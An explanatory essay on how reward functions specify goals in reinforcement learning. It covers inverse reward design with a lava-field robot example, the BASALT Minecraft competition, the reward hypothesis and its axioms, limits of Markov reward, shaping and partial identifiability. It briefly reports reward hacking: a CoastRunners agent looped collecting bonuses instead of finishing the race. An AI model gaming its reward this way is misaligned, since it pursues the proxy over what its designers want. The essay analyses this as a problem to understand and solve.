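# What a reward function tells an agent, and what reinforcement learning assumes it tells

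## Reward functions and the claim about their information

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by acting on its environment and receiving numerical rewards. A reward function assigns a reward to each situation the agent may reach. People write this function by hand or train it on human judgements, and the agent learns behaviour that earns the highest total reward it can find. This method produced programs that play Go, Dota and StarCraft, and developers now also use it in training language models.

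A reinforcement learning algorithm maximises a reward function, and the designer relies on the same function to convey what the agent should do. Since 2017 a group of researchers, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that these two uses are poorly matched, because the algorithm relies on the function's values in every situation although the designer has checked them in only a few.

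### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP as a set of states (the situations that can occur), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function $r$ that gives each state a number, and a horizon $H$, the number of steps before the process stops. For a robot crossing a field, the state could be the square it stands on and the actions steps north, south, east and west.

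A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of states, and the total reward is the sum of their numbers. Since chance can enter at every step, the quantity that matters is the expected total, meaning the average over everything that might happen. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on that average:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t)\;\middle|\;\pi\right]$$

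Here $\pi$ is a policy, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey, lets the reward depend on the action as well and adds a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Neither change affects the argument.

The five parts differ in how an agent can come to know them. States, actions and transitions concern how the world works, and an agent can learn about them by moving around: it will find out soon enough that grass slows its wheels. It will not find out by moving around that its owner minds tracks on the lawn. That second kind of knowledge, about how to value outcomes, is normative information, and in an MDP it enters only through the reward function. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on using language models to write reward functions, draws the standard conclusion that the choice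 of reward function "entirely determines" the behaviour that the agent learns. (This holds for a fixed environment. The same reward function in a different environment can produce very different behaviour.)

The definition of an MDP leaves open where $r$ comes from, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. The function someone supplies may not match what they want, so the literature distinguishes two reward functions. The true reward, $r^{*}$, would represent what the designer wants, and the agent never sees it. The proxy reward is the function the designer writes or trains, which only approximates $r^{*}$. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that agents end up with proxies because human preferences are too complex to codify. In one of their examples, an agent looks after a company's software. Its proxy reward might count the automatic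 tests that the code passes, whereas $r^{*}$ would reflect everything the company cares about in its software. The true reward is an idealisation, because it presupposes that the designer's preferences are settled enough for a single function to represent them.

### Alice's robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story. Alice, an engineer, wants a robot that travels reliably to a target. She expects it to meet grass lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise those kinds of ground and builds a reward function on its output. In one simulated version, the target is worth +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2. Once deployed, the robot comes to a field of lava, which Alice had not anticipated.

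Suppose two routes are each ten squares long and end on the target. A route entirely over dirt earns 9 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.9, and a route with four squares of grass earns 5 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.2 + 1 = 0.7. The robot takes the dirt route, and Alice is satisfied when she sees this. Now suppose a third route of the same length has three squares of lava. The perception system can only assign labels it has learned, so it gives lava one of those. If it labels lava "target", each square of lava earns +1 and the route scores 6 × 0.1 + 3 × 1 + 1 = 4.6, the highest of the three, so the robot drives into the lava. If it labels lava "grass", the robot avoids the lava, but only by luck, because Alice had no part in choosing the label.

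Giving the robot a proper lava detector would not have solved Alice's problem if she had left lava out of her sum. Lava would then have scored zero, which is better than the −0.2 she gave to grass. A reward function of this kind gives every terrain a score, including any its designer leaves out.

The algorithm treats the number that Alice's reward function gives each state as what she wants, for lava just as for grass. This is the literal reading of a reward function, in which the proxy reward defines what is wanted in every situation. But Alice's function reflects only the situations in which she tried the robot out or pictured it at work, which together make up the development environment. She could convey that dirt is better than grass and that the target is worth reaching, but she could convey nothing about lava because she had never thought of it.

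More testing on lava-free maps would not have helped either. A reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on all of them, so Alice could not have learned from watching it which of the two functions she had written.

The gap between what a reward function specifies and what its designer wants varies by setting. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that the successes in Go, Dota and StarCraft all came in domains with a well-defined reward function. The rules of Go settle who has won any finished game, so if a designer wants only winning and rewards it, the reward matches her aim even in positions she never imagined. In realistic settings, Shah and colleagues expect a hard-coded reward to be a rough proxy at best. Even a game's own score can be a poor proxy. An agent trained on the score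 of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, learned to loop forever collecting bonus items and never finish the race. This is reward hacking, getting a high proxy reward in a way the designer did not want.

### The reward function as an observation

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a robot should treat the designed reward as "an observation about the intended reward, rather than the definition", and should interpret it in the context in which the designer produced it. This is the evidential reading. Inferring goals from human behaviour was already an established idea; inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from demonstrations of a task, goes back to 2000. The 2017 paper added that writing a reward function is itself human behaviour, so the robot needs a model of how people write one.

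Bayes' rule is the standard arithmetic for learning from an observation. It starts from a prior, the probabilities given to the candidate answers before seeing the evidence. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that candidate were true. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 100%. These results are the posterior, the probabilities after seeing the evidence.

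Suppose the robot does not know whether Alice wants it to keep off grass or whether she wants it to keep off lava. There are then four candidate true rewards, and the robot gives each a prior of 25%. It observes that Alice wrote a reward function with a penalty for grass. Designers make mistakes, so assume she would include that penalty with probability 90% if she wants the robot off the grass and 10% if she does not. These probabilities do not depend on whether she wants the robot off lava, because she was not thinking about lava when she wrote the reward function.

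| What Alice wants | Prior | Chance she writes a grass penalty | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep off grass, keep off lava | 25% | 90% | 22.5% | 45% |
| Keep off grass, lava is fine | 25% | 90% | 22.5% | 45% |
| Grass is fine, keep off lava | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Grass is fine, lava is fine | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |

The products sum to 50%, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The robot is now 90% sure that Alice wants it off the grass, up from 50%. It is still only 50% sure that lava is bad, and had it started out 90% sure, it would have stayed at 90%. Alice's reward function provides no evidence about lava, so any caution the robot shows about lava has to come from the prior or from further evidence. A robot that takes the reward function literally would instead put 100% on the function Alice wrote. The inverse reward design model of Hadfield-Menell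 and colleagues uses the same rule, with a likelihood that depends on how well a proxy performs in the development environment.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In the example, the presence or absence of a grass penalty carries about 0.53 bits about Alice's wishes on grass and zero bits about her wishes on lava. Marklund and colleagues use the same measure to bound how much information a designer would have to convey for a very capable agent to be safe.

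### BASALT and the later statements of the claim

Four years after the lava story, the claim became the rationale for BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), a competition set in the video game Minecraft. The 2021 proposal says the fundamental problem is the practice of interpreting a reward function as "the single source of truth" about optimal behaviour in any circumstance, when it is only evidence about what the designer wants and may be flawed or incomplete. The proposal cites Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for this point, and the two papers share three authors, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell. In his newsletter, Shah connected the competition to an argument in Russell's book *Human Compatible* that AI systems treat their specifications as certain although these are typically wrong somewhere. The later statements therefore repeat one group's argument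 and give it no independent support.

The remedies differ, though, because the 2017 paper keeps the written reward and is about what can be inferred from it, whereas BASALT removes the reward. Entrants received four tasks in plain English: find a cave; make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it; build an animal pen beside a village house and bring a pair of animals into it; build a new house in the style of the village without damaging the village. On AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, the organisers called the absence of reward functions a "dramatic departure" from normal practice. Entrants could use any method they liked, and the organisers gave them recordings of people doing each task. Human judges then watched videos of two agents doing the same task and picked the better one, and TrueSkill, a rating system for game players, turned their choices into scores.

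The organisers had good reason to choose a game as open as Minecraft. In many standard test environments, the way the environment works already reveals the goal. Agents driven by curiosity alone, with no reward signal, tend to score well on Atari games, because an agent that does the wrong thing gets stuck or dies. In Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, an agent on a constant reward reached about a third of expert performance, since staying upright is a large part of the task. A high score in such an environment is therefore weak evidence that the designer's signal conveyed anything. In Minecraft people pursue all sorts of goals, and learning to survive does little to direct an agent towards waterfalls.

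Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that about 300 people registered and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. The winning team combined hand-written routines with an image classifier trained on roughly 82,000 labelled pictures. The runner-up used only imitation of the recordings. The third team tried a reward model, a neural network trained on judgements about which of two clips is better. The model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on every task, but training on its output did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out. The judgements came from an automatic rule (human clips beat agent clips, later clips beat earlier ones) rather than from people, which may be why they contained so little information about the tasks.

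*BEDD*, published by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues in 2023 after the second competition, reported that no agent had yet matched people. Two human experts had normalised scores of 2.43 and 2.17, the best program scored 0.73, and an agent acting at random scored −1.35. The scores show how hard the tasks were for the methods of the time, but not how much worse an entrant would have done with a hand-written reward, because the organisers' baseline was an imitation learner and not an agent trained on such a reward. BASALT does show that people can describe a task in a paragraph and judge attempts at it even when they could not write down its reward function.

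Shah stated the claim plainly in TalkRL's *Rohin Shah* (2022), a podcast episode. He explained that the algorithm treats the reward function as specifying the optimal behaviour in every possible circumstance. But the designer has not thought of all those circumstances and checked each one: "No, you did not do that." He recommended asking people what the system should do in particular situations, which is a question they can answer. The trained system will still meet situations that nobody asked about, and it will have to do something in them.

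## What reinforcement learning assumes a reward function says

A reward function and the transition rule together determine the expected total reward of every policy. These totals rank all policies from best to worst, and any two policies are either tied or ranked one above the other. The literal reading of a reward function is that the designer's preferences match this entire ranking.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as a notation whose meaning is a preference among policies. On this account, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and individual rewards matter only through how they rank policies. Multiplying every reward by ten would express the same preference.

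### Counting the policies in a small grid

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. The grid is four cells wide and three high, with a wall in one cell, a flag in another and a fire in a third. A robot earns +1 for reaching the flag and −1 for entering the fire, and either event ends the run. Nothing else earns a reward. In each of the other nine cells, the robot chooses to move up, down, left or right. If a policy is a fixed choice for each cell, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 policies, which make about 34 billion pairs. The two rewards and a discount factor determine how the two policies in each pair compare.

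Much of this is useful. If the designer had named only the best policy, she would have left open whether walking into the fire is worse than sitting in the starting corner forever. The reward function shows that the fire is worse, because it earns less than zero and sitting still earns zero.

Now suppose the floor is sometimes freshly painted. The robot can be in any of the nine cells with the paint wet or dry, so there are 18 situations and 4¹⁸ policies, about 69 billion. The reward function still ranks all of them. Because of the discount, a policy that makes the robot wait until the paint dries has a lower value than one that sends it straight across the wet floor to the flag. The designer never thought about wet paint and has no view on this choice, but on the literal reading she prefers footprints to a delay.

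If she had watched twenty policies in the original grid and found them in the right order, she would have confirmed the order of 190 pairs out of the 34 billion. The problem is somewhat smaller than it looks from those numbers, because the pairs are not independent and anyone who understands the grid can see that most of the other pairs are in the right order too, but she has no such understanding of the paint.

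There are still good reasons to want a complete order. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward function also has to rank the mediocre policies that training does find. A reward that covers only situations its designer has worked through would also give up the main attraction of reinforcement learning. Marklund and colleagues observe that a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how.

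### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, stated the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a person's goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They represent a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is the sequence of everything observed and done up to some point. Since chance affects what happens, the preference also has to cover lotteries, such as a 50% chance of one history and a 50% chance of another. Four of their conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar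 Morgenstern laid down for rational choice under uncertainty:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference between an apple and a banana is allowed, but having no view at all is not.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that yields an apple or chocolate to an equally weighted coin that yields a banana or chocolate.
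- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some weighting of the coin makes a toss for apple or chocolate exactly as good as a sure banana.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference meets these four conditions exactly when some utility function, a number for each outcome, has an expected value that reproduces it. This does not yet give a reward for each step, because the utility could depend on the whole history in any way at all. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write $t \cdot A$ for the history $A$ with one extra step $t$ put in front of it. In terms of the utility $u$, the axiom is

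$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them, but it cannot reverse which one is better.

To derive the reward function, let $B$ be the empty history and set its utility to zero. The equation becomes $u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$. Call $u(t)$ the reward for step $t$, and apply the same equation to the rest of the history, one step at a time. The utility of the whole history is then a discounted sum of rewards, which is the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises.

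A preference satisfies the five axioms if and only if it can be reproduced by a discount and a reward function that depends only on the latest step. The reward function is unique apart from its scale. The theorem is the best support for the literal reading because it shows that if the designer's preferences meet the axioms, one reward function can represent all of them, including her preferences about situations she will never see.

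The support depends heavily on completeness. Numbers are always comparable, so any reward function produces a complete order, even if the person who wrote it had none. The axiom requires that her own preferences be complete. Bowling and colleagues mention virtues such as justice and mercy, which some philosophers consider incomparable, and wet paint is a more ordinary case of a missing preference. The designer would surely form a view about paint if someone asked her, but then the theorem represents the preference she would have after considering everything, and she wrote her function before doing so.

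### "Reward is enough", and where the literal reading is right

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a hypothesis about ability. It holds that an agent maximising even a simple reward in a rich environment must acquire perception, memory, planning and social skill, without a separate objective for each, because success in that environment requires them. A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about the hiding places. The paper also conjectures that an agent could acquire such abilities in practice through trial-and-error learning, but it offers no guarantee of how quickly. People often confuse this hypothesis with Sutton's, but a footnote in the paper, which Sutton co-wrote, distinguishes the two.

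"Reward is Enough" uses AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, as its main evidence. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier research on Go had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned all of them from that one signal, including new opening sequences.

The paper also argues that the choice of reward may matter little for ability. An agent that earns +1 for each round pebble would have to learn about tides, navigate to beaches, use vehicles, persuade people to help and perhaps found a pebble-collecting corporation. That seems plausible, but if almost any reward will produce ability, then ability is no evidence that the reward was the right one. Another example in the paper is a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness, "as judged by occasional human inspection". Its expected skills include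 encouraging young children to make less mess. Some parents would want this and others would not, and a cleanliness score does not distinguish between them. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, dispute that a single number per step is enough when an agent must also be aligned with what people want.

The literal reading of the reward function is right for Go. Precup (2022), in the lecture slides *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI*, puts the number of positions at about 10¹⁷⁰ and calls the task "clear and specific". AlphaZero's designers had examined only a tiny fraction of those positions, but this did no harm because they only wanted the program to win and it could only place stones on a board. The same was true of chess and shogi, where the method also worked. The literal reading would have been wrong if the designers had also wanted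 games that beginners could learn from, because the reward doesn't measure that.

### Tasks that no reward function can express

Satinder Singh and Doina Precup co-wrote both "Reward is enough" and a paper with Abel and colleagues, published the same year, that examines what reward can express. The latter concerns Markov reward functions, which depend only on the latest step. Nearly all of reinforcement learning uses this kind.

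To study whether a reward function can express a task, Abel and colleagues define a task in three ways. It may be a set of acceptable policies, each of which should rank above every policy outside the set. It may be an ordering of policies, in which some are great, some good and some to be avoided. Or it may be an ordering of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that occur. For example, reaching the goal safely within thirty steps may be preferred to reaching a halfway point within twenty. For each definition, they prove that no Markov reward function can express certain tasks in certain environments.

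One of their counterexamples has only two states and two actions. A robot goes back and forth between two rooms and in each one switches on either a red light or a blue light. Its owner wants the rooms to have different colours but does not mind which room gets which. A Markov reward function can give each colour in each room its own reward. In the first room, red earns $a$ and blue earns $b$, and in the second, red earns $c$ and blue earns $d$.

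| First room | Second room | Acceptable? | Reward per round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | yes | $a + d$ |
| blue | red | yes | $b + c$ |
| red | red | no | $a + c$ |
| blue | blue | no | $b + d$ |

The two acceptable policies together earn $a + b + c + d$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of the four numbers can therefore make each acceptable policy earn more than each unacceptable one. If the acceptable policies tie for best, all four tie. Discounting does not change this, because it scales $c$ and $d$ by the same factor.

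Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom. The owner prefers a blue light in the second room after a red light in the first, and a red light after a blue one, so an earlier step reverses her preference about a later one. If the state also records the colour of the light in the other room, a reward of +1 whenever the colours differ captures her preference. This kind of failure is therefore less alarming than it first looks, although a designer has to notice it before she can repair it.

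Abel and colleagues also checked how common such failures are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and nearly every setting included some sets that no reward could express. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People's goals are not random sets of policies, so we can't infer from these shares how often a reward would fail to express a real goal.

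Other failures come from goals that are quite ordinary:

- A delivery firm wants to deliver as many parcels as it can while averaging at most one complaint a day. It prefers a plan with 10 parcels and 1 complaint to a plan with 14 parcels and 2 complaints, which breaks the limit. Now mix each plan with an even chance of a day off. The averages become 5 parcels with half a complaint and 7 parcels with 1 complaint, and the firm prefers the latter. This violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a constraint on an average can do so in general.
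- Someone may prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward function can build the standard forms of risk aversion into the total, at least for discount factors of 0.5 or more. Silver and colleagues list risk-averse goals among those that rewards can represent, but they let the reward depend on the whole history, so both statements can be true.
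- Pooled judgements can go round in a circle. In a case from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), people choose the first of three answers over the second two times in three, the second over the third equally often, and the third over the first equally often. Each answer would need a higher reward than the next, all the way round, which is impossible. This can happen even when every individual's own ranking is transitive.

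The limit most relevant to Alice and her robot arises when the environment changes. Abel and colleagues prove that even when a task can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the start. A designer who knows the building can list its dead ends and penalise them, but in another building the same list would penalise the wrong places. She would need a different reward function for each building, or one computed from the building's layout, which ordinary reward functions are not.

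*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on long games such as Zelda and argues for eliminating the reward function. Most of the field has instead kept rewards and extended them, using several rewards at once or rewards that depend on past events.

### Could express, does express, comes to pursue

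Arguments about reward often conflate three questions: whether some reward function could express what the designer wants, whether the function she wrote expresses it, and whether an agent trained on that function will come to pursue what she wants. The axioms and the counterexamples concern only the first. Whether trained agents pursue reward at all is a separate dispute, sharpest for language models, and Abel and colleagues set aside the effect of reward on learning when they prove their theorems.

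A suitable reward function can exist without the designer having written it. As far as anyone can tell, Alice's wishes about terrain meet all five axioms, and a function that gave lava −10 would have expressed them. The function she wrote also expresses a preference that meets all five axioms, that of someone who does not mind lava. The theorem applies to both preferences, so it does not help determine which one the designer has.

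Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for constructing the reward function from a preference that already covers every lottery over every history. A designer instead starts with a function, looks at some of the behaviour it produces, and stops when she is satisfied. With the discount fixed, the right function is unique up to rescaling, so any other function must get some comparison between histories wrong. Many of those comparisons will never arise in practice, which is why an imperfect function can serve for years.

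Abel and Ho give an everyday example of a reward function that goes wrong even though the right one is known. A runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours decides to reward herself each day that she beats the previous day's time. If she doesn't penalize herself for getting slower, her best policy is to alternate slow and fast days and collect the reward repeatedly. A 1999 result gives the form that an added reward must take to leave the best policy unchanged, and here it means that she must also penalize herself for getting slower.

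The same thing happens in the grid with the flag and the fire. In Abel and colleagues' simulation, the robot slips sideways 35% of the time. They named two extremely cautious policies as acceptable. In both, when the robot is next to the fire, it steers at right angles to its route, so that no slip can burn it, and waits for a slip to carry it forward. Their algorithm found a reward function under which exactly these two policies are best, and agents trained on it quickly learned one of them. Agents trained on the usual +1 and −1 settled, on average over 50 runs, on slightly different behaviour. So even with nine cells to decide in, the obvious reward function did not express the task. The algorithm could find one that did only because Abel and colleagues had already specified the acceptable policies cell by cell.

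## What a designer's reward function actually pins down

Designers usually start with a guess at a reward function, not a ranking of policies. They train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, change a number or two and train again until the behaviour looks right. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares automated versions of this loop. The designer has approved only the behaviour she saw before she stopped.

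### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the designer's task a formal statement. They separated the reward, which the agent learns to maximise, from the fitness, by which the designer judges the trained agent. The word comes from biology, where animals respond to hunger and thirst but evolution scores them on reproduction. For a robot that grasps objects, the reward might add up the gripper's closeness to the object, its contact with it and the height of the lift, while the fitness is how reliably the robot picks things up. The reward design problem is to find the reward function that produces the fittest agent:

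$$\hat r \in \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(r))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions the designer considers, $\mathcal{A}_M(r)$ is the policy a learning procedure produces by training on $r$ in environment $M$, and $F$ is the fitness of that policy.

The best reward function need not equal the fitness function. In Hungry Thirsty, a test problem from the same research, a creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its fitness is the number of steps on which it is not hungry, so drinking does not directly add to it. Yet the best reward function that Singh and colleagues found gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, which encourages the creature to drink. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*,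 argue that well-chosen rewards of this kind make up for an agent's limitations.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adapted the problem by moving the limitation from the agent to the designer. Their version has four parts: the true reward $r^*$, a model of the world in which the designer expects the agent to work, a set of proxy rewards she can choose from, and how she expects an agent to behave in that world under each proxy. She tries to choose a proxy that leads the agent to do well by $r^*$, but she may make mistakes.

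In both versions, the designer solves the problem for one environment or one set of environments. Alice could therefore solve hers perfectly and still have a reward function that is useless when there is lava. A designer can also choose a number because it makes learning easier, so the number need not correspond to anything the designer values.

### Dirt, grass and two inequalities

Suppose Alice changes her rewards to −0.1 for a cell of dirt, −0.3 for a cell of grass and +1 for the target. On her test map, the robot can reach the target across six cells of dirt or three cells of grass. The dirt cells add up to −0.6 and the grass cells to −0.9, so the robot takes the dirt. Alice approves and makes no further changes.

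Let $d$ be the penalty for a dirt cell, $g$ the penalty for a grass cell and $T$ the reward for reaching the target, all positive. The robot prefers the dirt route when $6d < 3g$, so the penalty for grass must be more than twice the penalty for dirt ($g > 2d$). It sets out when the reward exceeds the total penalty along the dirt route ($T > 6d$). Every reward function that satisfies these two inequalities produces the same route on this map, including the following five.

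| Dirt | Grass | Target | Lava | Total by dirt | Total by grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.3 | +1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| −0.1 | −0.21 | +1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| −0.1 | −50 | +1 | 0 | 0.4 | −149 |
| −0.1 | −0.3 | +1 | −100 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| −1 | −3 | +10 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The first row is Alice's function, which has an exact value for each terrain, including a zero for lava because she left it out. Her approval of the test run showed only that she prefers this dirt route to this grass route, and arriving to staying at home.

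Those two facts also determine the better route on some other maps. If $g > 2d$, the robot should take dirt on any map where the dirt route has at most two cells for each cell of grass, such as eight of dirt against five of grass. They don't determine the better route when the choice is between five cells of dirt and two of grass, because dirt is better under Alice's function (0.5 against 0.6) and grass is better under the function in the second row (0.5 against 0.42).

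Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use this distinction to decide which questions to ask a person. For two outcomes, they compute the largest and smallest difference in total reward across all reward functions that fit the answers so far. If one difference is positive and the other negative, the pair is contested and the question is worth asking. If both have the same sign, the answer is already known. Alice's evidence settles eight against five but leaves five against two contested.

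She could narrow the range of $g/d$ with more maps. If she approves of dirt on the map with five cells of dirt against two of grass, then $g > 2.5d$. On a map with seven cells of dirt against two of grass, her function sends the robot over the grass, and if she approves of that too, then $g < 3.5d$. With enough maps, the bounds would close in on 3, until the routes were so close in value that she no longer cared. She would still learn nothing about lava from maps without it.

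So the choice of test environments matters, and intuition is a poor guide to it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that proposes the next environment for the designer to look at. In driving experiments with a simulated designer, it recovered better rewards than choosing environments at random or picking those that a heuristic rated difficult. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, including a fairly empty road with two other vehicles where the car crashed. The method can only propose environments it has been given, so someone would still have to think of including one with lava.

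### Which differences between rewards matter

The last row of the table is Alice's function multiplied by ten, so it agrees with the first row on every possible map. The other rows agree with the first only on some maps.

A second change is harmless everywhere. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. Their safe form starts from a potential, which is any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number (with zero for states that end the run). The new reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ is

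$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Add this up along a route. Each potential that one step adds, the next step subtracts, and only the potential of the starting state is left over. Every route from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount.

Suppose there is no discounting on Alice's map, and the potential of a cell is −0.1 times its distance from the target. A robot that starts four cells away then earns an extra 0.1 for each step towards the target, and 0.4 in total on any route that gets there. The dirt route goes from −0.6 to −0.2 and the grass route from −0.9 to −0.5. The gap is still 0.3, but the robot now gets a hint at every step. It can't gain by going in circles, because the extra rewards around any loop back to the starting cell add up to zero. The marathon runner's daily reward broke this rule.

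Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that an added reward of any other form changes the best policy in some environment. So only a potential-based shaping reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

Scaling and potentials are safe under any transition rule because neither depends on it, but most other changes are safe only for a particular transition rule. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function would leave which kinds of evidence unchanged. A reward function is partially identifiable when several candidates fit the evidence equally well and no further evidence of the same kind could separate them. The paper sorts all reward functions into groups whose members would have produced identical data, so the data can narrow the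 true reward down to one group but no further.

Someone who watches an agent that always acts optimally learns which actions are best in the states it visits. They learn almost nothing about the reward in states it never visits, except that it is too low to make the agent leave its route. Alice's lava could be worth −100 or 0, or have a modest positive value if it lies far enough out of the way.

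None of this matters if the designer only wants an optimal policy for the same environment, because every reward function in the group has the same optimal behaviour there. It can matter when she uses the reward in a different environment. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong result about this for rewards that can depend on where an action leads. For example, suppose a robot slips on half of its attempts to cross some ice. One reward function gives +1 for a clean crossing and −1 for a slip, and another gives −1 for a clean crossing and +1 for a slip. Both average zero per attempt, so they produce the same behaviour on this ice, and no amount of observation there would distinguish them. If the robot gets better wheels and slips only one time in ten, the averages become +0.8 and −0.8. A robot with the first reward then seeks out the ice, while a robot with the second avoids it.

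More generally, the theorem shows that wherever the new environment's transition rule differs from the old one's, a reward function that fits the old evidence perfectly can have any expected reward. This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action, but the ambiguity about unvisited states remains. The analysis also assumes unlimited data and people who behave exactly as modelled, so a real designer has less information than these theorems assume.

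### How people write reward functions

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. The researchers then watched 30 people design reward functions this way. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to train the best creature they could for Hungry Thirsty, with a bonus for the top ten. They chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

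Booth and colleagues called a reward function valid for a layout if the best policy under it did as well on the real task as the best policy under the fitness itself. Of the final reward functions, 83% were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were valid when they were in opposite corners.

One participant gave 1.0 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. This function was valid in the adjacent layout, but in the opposite layout the best policy under it was to stay hungry and never set off for the food. The creature has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step, and a thirsty creature cannot eat. It reaches the food still able to eat about 73% of the time on a three-step walk, but only about 39% of the time on a nine-step walk. Staying near the water earns 0.5 a step without that risk. The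 four rewards satisfied the inequality for the short walk but not the one for the long walk, just as a grass penalty can be right on one of Alice's maps and wrong on the next.

The participants' comments suggest how this happens. Most of them (83%) described rating how good each situation was, for instance by giving the best +1, the worst −1 and the others something in between. Only 30% mentioned that the rewards would accumulate over time. Someone who works this way knows how the four situations rank but writes down four numbers, which the algorithm then adds up. One participant who did this wrote a reward function whose best policy was to drink water forever.

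The study was limited to a single toy task, one hour per person and a sample made up mostly of students. A serious project would involve far more testing, but it would also have far more than four numbers to get right.

Participants often kept editing after they had a valid function, and many of the edits made it worse. Booth and colleagues re-ran every function that each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a function that did much better than their final choice under at least one of the algorithms. This criterion is fairly easy to meet, since doing much better under any one of the three is enough.

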